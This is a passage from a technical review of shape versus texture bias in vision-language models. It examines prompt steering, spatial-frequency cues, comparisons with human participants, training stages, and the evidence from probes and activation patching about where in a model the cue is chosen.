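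Gavrikov and colleagues call an edit steering only while accuracy on one cue rises as accuracy on the other falls. An edit that goes too far destroys one cue completely, and the model can no longer choose between two. This had evidently happened with InternVL-Chat 1.1 when the images were cut into 64 shuffled pieces, where its shape bias was 6.1%. Shape accuracy is shape bias multiplied by cue accuracy, so it was at most 6.1%, and random guessing would name the shape in one image out of sixteen, or 6.25%. The low shape bias therefore reflects the absence of a visible shape and is not evidence of a strong preference for texture.

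InternVL-Chat 1.1 and LLaVA-NeXT 7B could both recognise many textures that they did not name when the shape was intact. Since cue accuracy never fell below 48.6%, InternVL-Chat must have named the texture in at least 548 shuffled images, compared with about 340 of the originals. For LLaVA-NeXT, the number rose from about 400 to at least 534.

A prompt cannot work in this way, because it doesn't change the image. *GGSS* (2026), a study of how to reduce social bias in VLMs, confirmed for Qwen3-VL-4B that the image vectors leaving the connector are the same whatever the prompt. A third approach alters the vectors inside the language model, without changing the image or the question. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes such a method for conflicts between an image and general knowledge, such as a photograph of a blue banana. The method averages the model's internal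 vectors over altered images, subtracts the average over unaltered ones, and uses the difference as a direction for steering. Researchers could calculate a direction for shape and texture in a similar way.

### Coarse and fine detail

If prompts can shift the balance between shape and texture, they might also shift other visual preferences. Gavrikov and colleagues tested this with a second set of conflict images, in which the two cues are low and high spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are the gradual changes from light to dark that remain visible in a blurred photograph, and high frequencies are the sharp edges and small details that blurring removes.

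The researchers randomly paired ImageNet photographs from different classes, using the same sixteen classes as before. They converted each photograph to greyscale and cropped it to 224 by 224 pixels. They then combined 30% of the low-frequency components of one photograph with 70% of the high-frequency components of the other. One of the resulting 1,200 images has the coarse layout of an airplane and the fine detail of a bottle. Low-frequency bias is the share of answers that match the photograph supplying the low frequencies, among all answers that match either photograph.

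They used the same automated search, now to raise or lower low-frequency bias:

| Model | Prompt | Low-frequency bias | Cue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Neutral | 34.5% | 92.92% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Searched, to raise the bias | 38.6% | 90.33% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Searched, to lower the bias | 32.9% | 91.33% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Neutral | 52.4% | 82.83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Searched, to raise the bias | 54.5% | 84.25% |
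| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Searched, to lower the bias | 48.7% | 82.67% |

The full range is less than 6 points for each model, about a quarter of the range for shape and texture on InternVL-Chat 1.1. The researchers report that two of the four changes, the rise from 34.5% to 38.6% and the fall from 52.4% to 48.7%, are statistically significant. The evidence for both is modest because the standard error of such a difference would be about 2 points if the scores were independent, and the search picked these prompts because they scored well on the same images. A test that ignores this selection overstates the significance of the changes.

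The way people usually describe images may partly explain why the effect is smaller. Captions often mention an object's shape or surface appearance, so a VLM has had many chances to connect those words with images. They rarely mention spatial frequencies, which a prompt has to paraphrase as "the blurry background form" or "the fine lines". The range may also depend on what the encoder preserves, as Gavrikov and colleagues note.

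The neutral scores are also a reason not to equate shape with coarse structure. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a stronger shape bias than LLaVA-NeXT 7B on the original conflict images, yet here it followed the fine detail in about two thirds of its matching answers, while LLaVA-NeXT 7B was almost evenly balanced. Sharp edges help to define an outline, but they are high-frequency information.

### People told to ignore shape

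Geirhos and colleagues ran a version of the prompt experiment on people before VLMs of this kind existed. Besides the ten participants given neutral instructions, they told ten others to identify the shape and ignore the texture, and another ten to do the reverse. Each group saw all 1,280 images, and nobody took part in more than one group.

People who tried to ignore the shape still chose it in about 70% of the decisions that matched either the shape or the texture, compared with 96% under the neutral instructions. They were also slower, with a median reaction time of 942 milliseconds, compared with 828 for the neutral group and 827 for the group that looked for shape. The almost identical times for the last two groups suggest that people look for the shape by default. Similarly, the texture prompt changed the VLMs' answers more than the shape prompt, which often had little effect.

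Gavrikov and colleagues draw a cautious parallel between people and models, since both can follow the instruction to some extent but have difficulty going completely against their default. How close the parallel is depends on the measure. The share of shape decisions fell by about 27% in people (from 95.9% to 70%) and about 28% in InternVL-Chat 1.1 (from 68.3% to 49%). In odds, the human change is much larger. People went from 23 shape answers for every texture answer to a little over 2, a tenfold change, while the model went from about 2 to about 1. People still had a clear shape bias after this large change because they started so far towards shape.

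People and models were also tested under different conditions. Participants had only 1.5 seconds to click on an icon, so some may have responded to the shape before they could stop themselves, whereas a VLM has no such deadline. The prompt for InternVL-Chat 1.1 was the best that a search found, while the participants received a single instruction that nobody had optimised.

### A change in what the model sees, or in the question

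Either shape or texture is a correct answer to a neutral question, so the model's choice reveals its preference. A prompt that asks for texture makes "bottle" the only correct answer for the bottle-textured elephant. A model that recognises both cues and follows instructions will then switch from "elephant" to "bottle", even if it processes the image exactly as before.

Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that one can "talk VLMs into seeing the world differently", but elsewhere they write, more cautiously, that steering by language does not fundamentally change the reliance on the underlying cue. The scores are compatible with the more modest interpretation that the model has information about both cues and the prompt affects which one it reports. This is still a real ability, since a VLM that had lost all information about the texture could not follow a prompt to identify it.

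The limited range of steering does not necessarily mean that the models resist the instruction. If a model cannot recognise the texture, it still has to choose one of the sixteen options, and the visible shape is an obvious fallback. The human recognition rates from the REFINED-BIAS study (42% for texture and 78% for shape) show how large this effect could be. Suppose an observer with these abilities follows the texture instruction perfectly and names the shape only if she does not recognise the texture. If the two abilities are independent:

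texture answers = 42%

shape answers = 58% × 78% ≈ 45%

shape bias = 45 ÷ (45 + 42) ≈ 52%

Her shape bias would be about 52%, although she never chooses the shape when she recognises the texture. Only someone who identifies every texture can score 0% on these images. The people in the laboratory scored well above 52%, so they either failed to suppress some shape answers or recognised fewer textures under time pressure.

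With its most texture-biased prompt, InternVL-Chat 1.1 gave roughly 547 texture answers, about the same as its minimum of 548 for the shuffled images. The prompt may therefore have already brought out most of the textures the model can recognise, and the model may have given many of the remaining 525 shape answers only because it could not recognise the texture. This is uncertain because 548 is only a lower limit and shuffling makes some textures harder to recognise. After training on ImageNet labels, CLIP named the texture in 674 images, so at least one encoder can extract more.

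A researcher could settle this by measuring the prompt's effect only on images for which the model names the texture after shuffling and the shape after noise is added. If the texture prompt brought the shape bias on these images close to zero, cues the model can't recognise would explain most of the apparent limit. If the shape bias stayed near 50%, the model would be failing to use textures it can identify.

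Researchers would need images with only one correct answer to test whether a prompt changes more than the choice of answer. A black silhouette of an elephant has no useful texture, so "elephant" is right whatever the question emphasises. If the prompt "Based on its surface, which category does the image most resemble?" made a model much worse at naming silhouettes, the prompt would be interfering with the model's use of shape, since no competing texture could explain the errors. Researchers would also need a control question of similar length to rule out simple confusion. If accuracy on silhouettes stayed the same while answers to the conflict images shifted towards texture, the prompt would more likely be affecting only which of two recognised objects the model names.

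## What outputs and training stages show about where the cue is chosen

The prompt experiments changed VLMs' answers, but they did not show which part of a model chooses between shape and texture. Gavrikov and colleagues argue that the encoder passes on evidence for both cues and the language model then suppresses one, so that "the actual biasing happens in the LLM". They compare this with an ordinary image classifier, whose features can contain shape information even when its final layer assigns a label based on texture. But they also write that the encoder's own bias directs the final decision.

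The two statements are compatible if "biasing" means settling on one answer. The language model has to turn evidence for both an elephant and a bottle into a single letter. That doesn't explain why the answer is usually the elephant. The encoder's vectors might make the elephant slightly easier to recognise than the bottle, and the language model might pick the stronger candidate. The default preference for shape would then come from the encoder, even though the language model made the final choice.

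### Where the question enters the model

In LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, neither the encoder nor the connector receives the question. The connector passes on the same vectors H for a given image whatever the user asks, so only the language model can make the answer depend on the question. When Mixtral's first prompt lowered the shape bias of LLaVA-NeXT 7B from 59.4% to 50.9%, the whole difference therefore arose in the language model.

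The order of the image and the question limits how this can happen, because each token in a language model like LLaVA's can draw only on the tokens before it. The question can affect how the language model processes the image vectors only if it comes before the image. In either order, it can affect what later tokens take from those vectors. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA with the image sometimes before the first question and sometimes after it.

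This argument explains the difference in score between two prompts, but not the neutral score of 59.4%, which could still depend mostly on H. Comparing two prompts keeps H fixed, so it cannot show how the score would change with a different encoder.

InstructBLIP (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an exception because its connector takes the question as input. The connector is a Q-Former, a small network with a fixed set of trained vectors called queries. Each query can draw on all the patch vectors and condenses what it finds into one vector (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). With 32 queries, for example, the 256 patches of an image 224 pixels wide become 32 vectors. In the older BLIP-2, these vectors are the same for every question. In InstructBLIP, the queries also exchange information with the words of the question, so a request for texture could make the connector pass on more about the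 bottles and less about the elephant's outline.

To test whether this design helps, Dai and colleagues removed the question from the connector's input in the version with the Flan-T5-XL language model. The model's average score on the datasets used in training fell from 94.1 to 89.8, and its accuracy on science questions with images fell from 70.4% to 63.4%. The connector therefore uses the question, although these tests did not test conflicts between shape and texture.

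InstructBLIP also weakens the case that the cue is chosen in the language model. Dai and colleagues trained only the connector and kept the encoder and the language model frozen. InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, which had the highest shape bias in the multiple-choice test (73.8%), therefore contains a language model whose weights were never adjusted for images. Any difference in shape bias between InstructBLIP and its encoder must come from the connector or from what the language model had already learned from text.

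Gavrikov and colleagues did not include InstructBLIP in their tests with biased prompts, so the exception does not affect their result for LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Too little is public about Gemini and Qwen-VL Max to rule out a similar connector. A researcher could separate the two routes in InstructBLIP by giving the connector and the language model different questions. If a texture question given only to the connector lowered shape bias, that would show that a prompt can also change the choice through the connector.

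### Nearly certain answers

Gavrikov and colleagues also measured the models' confidence. Each option in the multiple-choice prompt is a single letter, so they used the probability of that letter as the model's confidence in the option. They applied a softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, and put all tokens that were not valid options into a separate class. This works only for models that consistently answer with one letter and whose scores are accessible. The researchers report results for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, InternVL-Chat 1.1 and MoE-LLaVA-Phi2.

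Given an image of an elephant with the texture of a bottle, all three models would typically assign a probability near 1 to one answer letter and near 0 to the others, rather than splitting it between "elephant" and "bottle". For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second most probable option was not the conflicting cue in 70.7% of cases, and only 17.7% of the top-two pairs contained both the shape and the texture. The researchers conclude that the language model effectively disregards the other cue.

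The second of these percentages is higher than it looks. If the model had lost all trace of the other cue, the runner-up would be one of fifteen remaining options, and it would match the conflicting cue in about 6.7% of cases. This would hold even if the runner-up were always a similar animal or vehicle, because each shape class occurs equally often with every texture class. The observed figure is more than two and a half times as high, so some information about the losing cue evidently reaches the output. (The two percentages do not add up to 100%, and Gavrikov and colleagues do not say which answers each one covers.)

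The biased prompts are further evidence that the unchosen cue is not completely lost. LLaVA-NeXT 7B named more textures when given Mixtral's prompt about surfaces, even though the image vectors were the same. A cue can therefore have almost no probability under the neutral question and still be available for a different question.

Even if the other cue had vanished from the output, this would not show where the model made its choice. Suppose the encoder's vectors favour the elephant over the bottle by a small margin m, and a later step multiplies the margin by k before the softmax. With only two options, the probability of "elephant" is:

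p(elephant) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × m))

With m = 0.2, the probability of "elephant" is 73% when k = 5 and 99.3% when k = 25. The later step raises the probability to near certainty, but "elephant" was already ahead before it. The probability would be just as high if the encoder had discarded the bottle altogether, or if the language model had received two equally strong cues and selected one.

Comparing the VLMs' confidence with the encoders' would have helped, but Gavrikov and colleagues report only the encoders' shape bias and cue accuracy. CLIP's confidence could easily be as high as the VLMs', because Radford and colleagues trained it with a multiplier of up to 100 on the cosine similarities. At 100, similarities of 0.25 for "elephant" and 0.22 for "bottle" would give "elephant" a probability of about 95% in a choice between the two.

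This multiplier affects confidence but not the order of the options, so it would be better to compare the second-ranked options. A researcher could count how often CLIP's two highest-ranked classes are the image's shape and texture. If this happened in 60% of images for CLIP and 17.7% for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, information about the second cue would probably have been lost after the encoder. If the two figures were similar, the VLM's narrow choice would not be evidence that the language model suppresses the second cue.

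Training offers a simpler explanation for the certainty. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* lists 66,000 multiple-choice examples among the training data of LLaVA-1.5. They end with the instruction "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly", which is also the last line of the prompt in the cue-conflict test. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −log p(correct letter)

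The loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct letter approaches 1. Ordinary questions have only one right answer, so a model trained this way learns to put nearly all the probability on one letter. This training doesn't teach it to split the probability, say 60% to 40%, as might suit an ambiguous picture. A useful control would be to show the model an object that is not among the sixteen options, such as a piano. If it still put nearly all the probability on one letter, its confidence would reflect the answer format more than the evidence in the image.

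Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge that the finding may not apply to every VLM, but the models tend to make errors on the same images, which they take as a hint that it does. This is weak support, because two models can make the same errors for different reasons. If several VLMs share an encoder that represents the elephant poorly in one image, they may all miss it, regardless of how their language models work.

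### Before and after training the language model

If training the language model on images created the preference for shape, a VLM should lack this preference before that training. We can test this with LLaVA-1.5 7B because its developers trained it in the same two stages as the original LLaVA. In Stage 1, they trained only the connector, on 558,000 image-caption pairs. In Stage 2, they trained both the connector and the language model, on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers.

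Gavrikov and colleagues tested the model on the captioning task at the end of each training stage. They could not use multiple choice because the Stage 1 model produced either gibberish or consistently wrong answers.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B, captions | After Stage 1 | After Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Cue accuracy | 73.25% | 76.08% |
| Captions naming exactly one class | 54.1% | 73.8% |
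| Captions naming no class | 31.4% | 19.2% |
| Captions naming more than one class | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 143.5 | 12.1 |
| Shape bias without generic captions | 64.5% | 62.8% |

Shape bias hardly changed because shape and texture answers increased by similar proportions, from about 543 to 561 for shape and from about 336 to 352 for texture. The standard error of the difference in shape bias would be about 2.3 points if the two scores were independent. The test could therefore have missed a real change of 4 points, but not one as large as the gap between CLIP and ResNet-50.

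Both scores are also close to those of CLIP alone, which range from 59.8% to 61.5% depending on the wording of the class names. The simplest explanation is that the encoder's output already contained the preference and neither stage of training changed it much. The similarity could be partly a coincidence, since CLIP chose among sixteen classes while the VLM wrote free descriptions.

The Stage 1 test shows only that the preference can arise without training the language model on images. It does not measure what the encoder would do without a language model, because the Stage 1 model still contains a complete one. A language model trained only on text might already favour the kind of evidence that shape provides, or the connector might have learned from captions to emphasise that evidence.

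The original LLaVA's connector has only limited ways to influence which cue the model uses. Its matrix W translates each patch vector separately, so it cannot combine an elephant's trunk in one patch with its legs in others. It can, however, weaken one type of information in every patch, such as whatever distinguishes glass from skin. The two-layer connector in LLaVA-1.5 can change each vector in more complicated ways, but it also works on one patch at a time, so the encoder or the language model has to assemble the whole outline.

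### Shorter captions or a forgotten cue

The share of captions that named exactly one class did rise, by 19.7 points. Gavrikov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model makes stronger predictions but forgets one cue. However, most of the rise came from images whose captions had previously named no class, so the model had not dropped a cue for them. The share of captions that named no class fell by 12.2 points, while the share that named several fell by only 7.5 points, or about 90 images.

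The researchers describe the Stage 1 captions as repetitive and noisy, so a caption could name two of the sixteen classes and be wrong about one or both. Showing that the model loses a cue would require counting the captions that name both the image's shape class and its texture class.

Length is another possible explanation. Stage 2 captions were about a twelfth as long, which leaves less room for a second object. The Stage 2 training data contain 22,000 requests for a one-sentence caption and another 244,000 examples from datasets with requests for a single word or phrase, so the model may have learned to follow instructions to keep its response short. However, long captions do not always name more classes. Qwen-VL Max wrote 152 tokens on average and named more than one class in about 7% of its captions, the same share as the final LLaVA-1.5 7B.

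A fair comparison would match caption length, for example by asking the Stage 2 model for a long description and cutting both models' captions after the same number of tokens. If the Stage 2 model still mentions both cues less often, training has probably made it more selective.

Shape bias fell from 64.5% to 62.8% once the researchers excluded generic captions, so they also suggest that Stage 2 increases texture bias. But the 1.7-point difference is not good evidence of a change in either direction, because it is smaller than its standard error of about 2.4 points and the two scores cover different images.

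Researchers might still be able to run the multiple-choice test on the Stage 1 model if they did not ask it to write a letter. For some multiple-choice datasets, Dai and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each candidate answer and took the most probable one. Doing the same with the sixteen class names would not require the Stage 1 model to follow the multiple-choice format, and it would let researchers test biased prompts before Stage 2. If a request for texture already lowered the shape bias at that point, the ability to follow the request would come from the language model's training on text.

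### What zero-shot classification measures

The claim that the language model causes the bias rests partly on differences in shape bias between VLMs and their encoders. But an encoder produces only vectors, so it has no shape bias until some rule turns those vectors into a label. CLIP's score of 59.8% therefore describes the encoder together with the zero-shot rule, which uses a single vector for the whole image. A different rule could give the same encoder a different score.

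LLaVA gives its language model the grid of patch vectors instead of that single vector. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of the grid, one from the encoder's last layer and one from the layer before. On a set of science questions, accuracy was 90.92% with the earlier layer and 89.96% with the last. They suggested this was because the last layer focuses more on global and abstract properties, while the layer before it keeps more local detail.

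This matters for cue-conflict images because texture is mostly local, while an outline extends across many patches. The patch vectors may contain more information about the bottles than the single vector. A VLM could then name the texture more often than CLIP only because it receives different information. It could also name the shape more often than CLIP if its language model were better at combining patches. The difference between the two scores cannot separate these effects.

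InstructBLIP's Q-Former also starts from patch vectors. However, the newer *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) keeps the encoder's [CLS] token, a vector that summarises the whole image, to retain global information while training aligns the image vectors with the language model.

The comparison is harder still for LLaVA-NeXT. The project's blog, LLaVA (2024), lists the settings for a baseline that combines CLIP with a 7B language model. The second stage of training updated the full model, including the encoder, whose learning rate was a tenth of the language model's. If the developers trained LLaVA-NeXT 7B the same way, its encoder differs from the published CLIP, and some of the model's disagreements with CLIP could come from the encoder. The argument about prompts still holds, because the encoder never receives the question.

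### What remains of the claim

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Gavrikov and colleagues make. In models like LLaVA, a prompt can change which cue the model uses after the encoder has finished, so the encoder's vectors must contain some information about both cues. The default preference may still come largely from the encoder. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the scores of the encoder, the Stage 1 model and the final model are within about two points of each other, which would be surprising if the language model set the preference independently.

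This may not apply to every VLM. Emu2-Chat's shape bias was 9.5 points lower than its encoder's, so something after the encoder, or the change in decision rule, can matter a good deal. The preference also may not belong to a single part of the model. Even in a simple classifier, the label depends on both the features and the final layer's weights.

Replacing only the encoder would be a more direct test. CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on ImageNet labels has the same architecture as the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 but a shape bias of only 32.1%. A researcher could train LLaVA-1.5 twice, once with each encoder, using the same language model and data. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* reports that full training takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. If the VLM with the fine-tuned encoder also scored near 32%, its preference would come mainly from the encoder. If it scored near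 60%, the connector and the language model would have restored the preference for shape, even though another decision rule had classified images mostly by texture from the same vectors.

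## What probes and interventions inside the models add

Researchers can also study how a VLM chooses between shape and texture by examining the vectors passed between its layers. A linear probe tests whether some information can be read from these vectors, and activation patching tests whether replacing them changes the model's answer. Only one of the studies below used cue-conflict images, and it tested vision networks without a language model, so the evidence about shape and texture in VLMs is mostly indirect.

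### Reading vectors and replacing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the vectors from one layer of a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. To test for elephant texture, for example, they would collect the vector h for many images with and without it, and fit weights w and a constant b:

p(elephant texture) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

If the probe labels new images correctly, the layer contains information about the texture in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Failure is less informative, because the layer may contain the information in a more complicated form.

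Activation patching intervenes while the model is running. The model first processes image A, and the researchers save its vectors at layer ℓ. They then run the model on image B and overwrite some of the vectors at that layer:

hᵢ(B) ← hᵢ(A) at layer ℓ, for each chosen position i

The later layers continue from this mixture. If the answer changes from B's to A's, the replaced vectors contained something the later layers use.

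A probe can detect information that a model never uses. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal for which of the two to report. Like a VLM asked for the texture, these networks had to answer from one cue and ignore the other. For each kind of evidence, the researchers found the single direction in the network's activity that best predicted it (R² of 0.77 for motion and 0.76 for colour). Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

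They then looked for a larger group of directions sufficient for each task. Removing 15 directions for motion, out of 256, lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%. So although the evidence about motion was easy to read from one direction, the network's answers depended on a larger part of its activity.

### Separate directions for content and style

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate directions in vision networks. They trained an invertible matrix Q that divides a network's vector h into three parts:

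Q · h = [content, style, remainder]

Content here means objects, their shapes and their layout, while style means texture, colours and the manner of painting. The researchers used style transfer to combine each of 800 photographs with each of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. They trained Q so that images made from the same photograph had similar content parts, and images made from the same painting had similar style parts.

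The researchers tested the result by finding each new image's nearest neighbours, once by content and once by style. In Swin-Base, a type of vision transformer, neighbours by style were 16 times as likely as neighbours by content to share the image's style. When the researchers only sorted the network's existing units into groups, without mixing them, this ratio fell to about 1. The same units therefore carry both content and style information, but in different combinations.

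Saha and colleagues repeated the test on the cue-conflict images by Geirhos and colleagues. The content part tended to retrieve images of the same shape class, and the style part retrieved images of the same texture class. But the separation was incomplete, because the content part was also good at retrieving images with the same texture. Saha and colleagues attribute this partly to the ease of the task. The way the images were made probably contributes too. Each texture photograph appears in about 25 of them, so a retrieved image can have exactly the same texture as the query image, such as the skin of the same elephant.

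This is the most direct evidence that a vision network can keep the two cues partly separate. It does not show that CLIP does so, or that a language model uses the two parts separately. Having separate directions for the cues also may not determine which one a model prefers. The ResNets, which usually follow texture on conflict images, were the main exception, because their style information was hard to retrieve from any part. As a next step, Saha and colleagues suggest a behavioural test that removes the content part and checks whether object recognition gets worse while texture judgements stay accurate.

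### From the encoder to the answer

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes at three stages of a VLM (the encoder's output, the connector's output and the language model's output) and compared their accuracy with that of the model's written answers. On dog breeds, where guessing would be right 6.6% of the time, probes on LLaVA-1.5 7B were 91.9% accurate at the encoder, 88.7% at the connector and 25.9% at the language model's output. Only 19.9% of the model's written answers were correct. With everyday objects in photographs, the drop was much smaller, from 96.8% at the encoder to 90.2% in the answers.

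The same study contains a test that is close to shape against texture. The researchers turned photographs into edge maps, which keep outlines but lose texture, colour and background. They also shuffled pieces of the photographs to damage shape. These images contain no conflict, because only one object class is ever correct. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each change cost, at the encoder and in the written answer:

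| Model | Edge maps, encoder | Edge maps, answer | Shuffling, encoder | Shuffling, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15.5 | 15.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 7.5 | 9.9 | 1.7 | 7.0 |

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that VLMs, unlike people, rely on texture more than shape. Their tests measure something different from the cue-conflict tests, in which shape biases were above 50%, so the results need not contradict each other. An edge map tests how well a model performs without texture, but it also removes other useful information and looks unlike most photographs. Shuffled image pieces may still show whole parts of an object. A model could therefore lose more accuracy on edge maps than on shuffled images and still follow shape when both cues are present.

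At the encoder, edge maps lowered both LLaVA models' scores far more than shuffling did, and the pattern was nearly the same in their answers. This fits the view that the language model largely inherits the encoder's strengths and weaknesses. However, shuffling lowered InstructBLIP's score by only 1.7 points at the encoder but by 7.0 in its answers. Something after the encoder evidently made the model more dependent on an intact arrangement.

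The probes may also underestimate how much information about shape the encoder's vectors contain. The researchers averaged each image's patch vectors before training the probes, which discards much of the information about where things are. On a task about whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, above or below another, the encoder probe for LLaVA-1.5 7B was 50.2% accurate, while the model itself answered 63.0% of questions correctly. A language model without the image scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the VLM must have used information in the encoder's vectors that the probe missed. An outline also depends on how patches are arranged, so averaging could hide more information about shape than about texture.

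### Changes that a probe detects and the answer ignores

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, combined probes with a change to the image. For each question, an automatic procedure found the relevant region and blurred it. Zhang then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

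sensitivity = Σₜ p(t | original image) × log(p(t | original image) ÷ p(t | blurred image))

Six VLMs answered questions from three benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, 40% to 97% of the questions had a sensitivity below 0.05, meaning the blur had almost no effect on the answer.

For 83 such questions, Zhang trained probes on each model's own encoder to tell blurred images from original ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but blurring changed the most probable answer token for only 2% to 11% of the questions. On questions where the blur did affect the output, the probes were right 86% to 91% of the time. Zhang interprets this as a routing failure, in which the encoder registers the change but that information does not reach the output.

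The gap is less striking than these figures suggest. Zhang calculates it by subtracting the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, but a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time. With 5% of answers changed, that probe would show a gap of 45 points. Zhang also chose the 83 questions because Qwen3-VL's output barely changed on them, which makes a low rate of changed answers almost certain for that model.

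More importantly, a stable answer can be correct. If a blurred spoon is still recognisable, a model asked whether there is a spoon should keep its answer. On one benchmark with such questions, Qwen3-VL's error rate was only 10.5% in the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive.

None of the images had conflicting shape and texture. The finding still illustrates how a VLM could receive evidence for the bottles and confidently answer "elephant". But the probe detected blur, not objects such as bottles, and as Zhang acknowledges, the study does not locate the loss within the language model. Zhang proposes activation patching across the connector to do so.

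### Visual processing in the language model

The language model may do some of the visual processing itself instead of leaving it all to the encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested this in LLaVA-type models by interrupting attention, the operation through which each position in a network draws information from others. The task was to identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's tail, from the image patches that cover them, and it requires context from the rest of the image.

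To measure success, they applied the language model's final step to the vectors of its intermediate layers. This technique, called the logit lens, turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher "tail" ranks at a patch on the tail, the better the model has identified the part:

score = 1 − log(rank) ÷ log(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, first place scores 1, tenth place 0.78 and hundredth place 0.56. The test covered 2,840 parts in 567 images.

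The researchers then isolated the patches of each part from the rest of the image. Doing this only in the language model barely lowered the scores, so the encoder had already supplied most of the context. Doing it in both networks made the scores collapse. When they did it only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss, especially in LLaVA-1.5 13B.

A language model can therefore combine information from different patches if the encoder has not done so. Recognising an elephant's outline requires the same kind of combination, so in principle a VLM could assemble shapes after the encoder, though it normally seems to do little of this. Takishita and colleagues used ordinary photographs and measured the vectors at the patches rather than the model's answers. Their result shows that the language model can combine this information, but not whether it prefers shape or texture.

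Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, also found that the language model refines visual information. They tested how well image vectors from LLaVA-OneVision 7B could be used to outline objects of a named class. The connector's output scored 51.1 and the best vectors inside the language model scored 54.6, where 100 is perfect overlap with the true outline. This comparison somewhat favours the language model, because its score is the best of many layers. On outlining tasks, performance rose until about layer 15 and then fell steeply.

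The same vectors often contained information that the model did not use in its answer. Liu and colleagues report this for a third of the questions about art style in one benchmark. Art style is more like texture than shape, so a VLM may well similarly fail to use texture information. But these questions contain no competing shape cue that could explain the omission.

### Prompts that change the image vectors

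When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the question cannot change the vectors at the image positions. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) puts the prompt before the image in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B and tests whether the prompt changes those vectors.

Their images showed simple coloured figures, such as a red heart and a green triangle. For each shape and colour, they calculated a direction from images shown without text:

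heart direction = average vector of all hearts − average vector of all objects

An object's vector extends further along this direction if it represents "heart" more strongly. Compared with a prompt that only listed the objects, the prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" strengthened the representation of each object's shape more than that of its colour. The equivalent prompt for colour strengthened colour more than shape.

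The researchers also tested whether the model uses such changes. In one experiment, they froze the vectors of the object the question referred to, so that later layers could not modify them. This reduced the model's confidence in the correct colour or shape. But freezing blocks all further processing at those positions, so the loss of confidence may not come only from the missing emphasis on shape or colour.

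Another experiment, by Song and colleagues, is stronger evidence that the image vectors matter. They calculated a direction that marks an object as relevant to the question, then added it to the vectors for some objects or subtracted it from the vectors for others. This changed 60% to nearly 100% of the previously correct answers, depending on the task. For example, a model counting green shapes answered "2" instead of "1" after the researchers marked a blue cross as relevant.

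These prompts resemble the requests for shape or texture on cue-conflict images more closely than anything else in the internal studies. But a heart's shape and colour do not compete for the same answer, whereas an elephant's outline and a bottle texture suggest two different object names. A texture prompt placed before a cue-conflict image might strengthen the texture information at the image positions. Running the same biased prompts before and after the image would show whether this adds to the prompt's effect.

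### When the image contradicts prior knowledge

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* studied a different conflict inside VLMs, between what an image shows and general knowledge. Ten models answered questions about images such as a blue banana. The colour shown scored higher than the usual colour for 58% to 96% of the 493 images with altered colours, depending on the model.

The researchers trained probes to read the colour at several depths in the network. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.86 a tenth of the way through and above 0.99 by the middle. Their confidence was about the same whether the model later answered correctly or not. The colour was therefore available even when the model failed to report it, so the researchers attribute its errors to how it weighs evidence, not to perception.

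They also used the logit lens to track the scores of the two answers across layers. On average, "blue" overtook "yellow" between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. The size of its lead in the final layer correlated strongly with a model's success rate (ρ = 0.847, across seven models). These two measures are close to the same thing, because they counted an answer as a success when "blue" led in the final layer.

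For the patching test, the team ran a model on both the blue banana and an ordinary yellow one. They copied vectors from the yellow run into the blue run at a single layer and counted how many of 100 answers changed from the visible colour to the usual one:

| Model | All positions | Image positions only | Text positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| InternVL2 8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
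| Qwen2-VL 7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Each layer receives only the vectors from the layer before it. If all the vectors at one layer come from the yellow banana, the model must give the same next token as it would for the yellow banana, whichever layer the researchers choose. The first column therefore doesn't prove that the chosen layer causes the decision, although the researchers take it as proof. The other two columns are more informative because they show that, at the tested layer, the answer still depended on colour information at the image positions, and most of that information had not yet moved to the text.

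Replacing only the vector at the last position switched at most 1% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. The study concludes that this common method fails in VLMs. However, it must work at some later layer, because the final layer's vector at the last position alone determines the next token. The low figure is therefore due more to the choice of layer than to a general property of VLMs.

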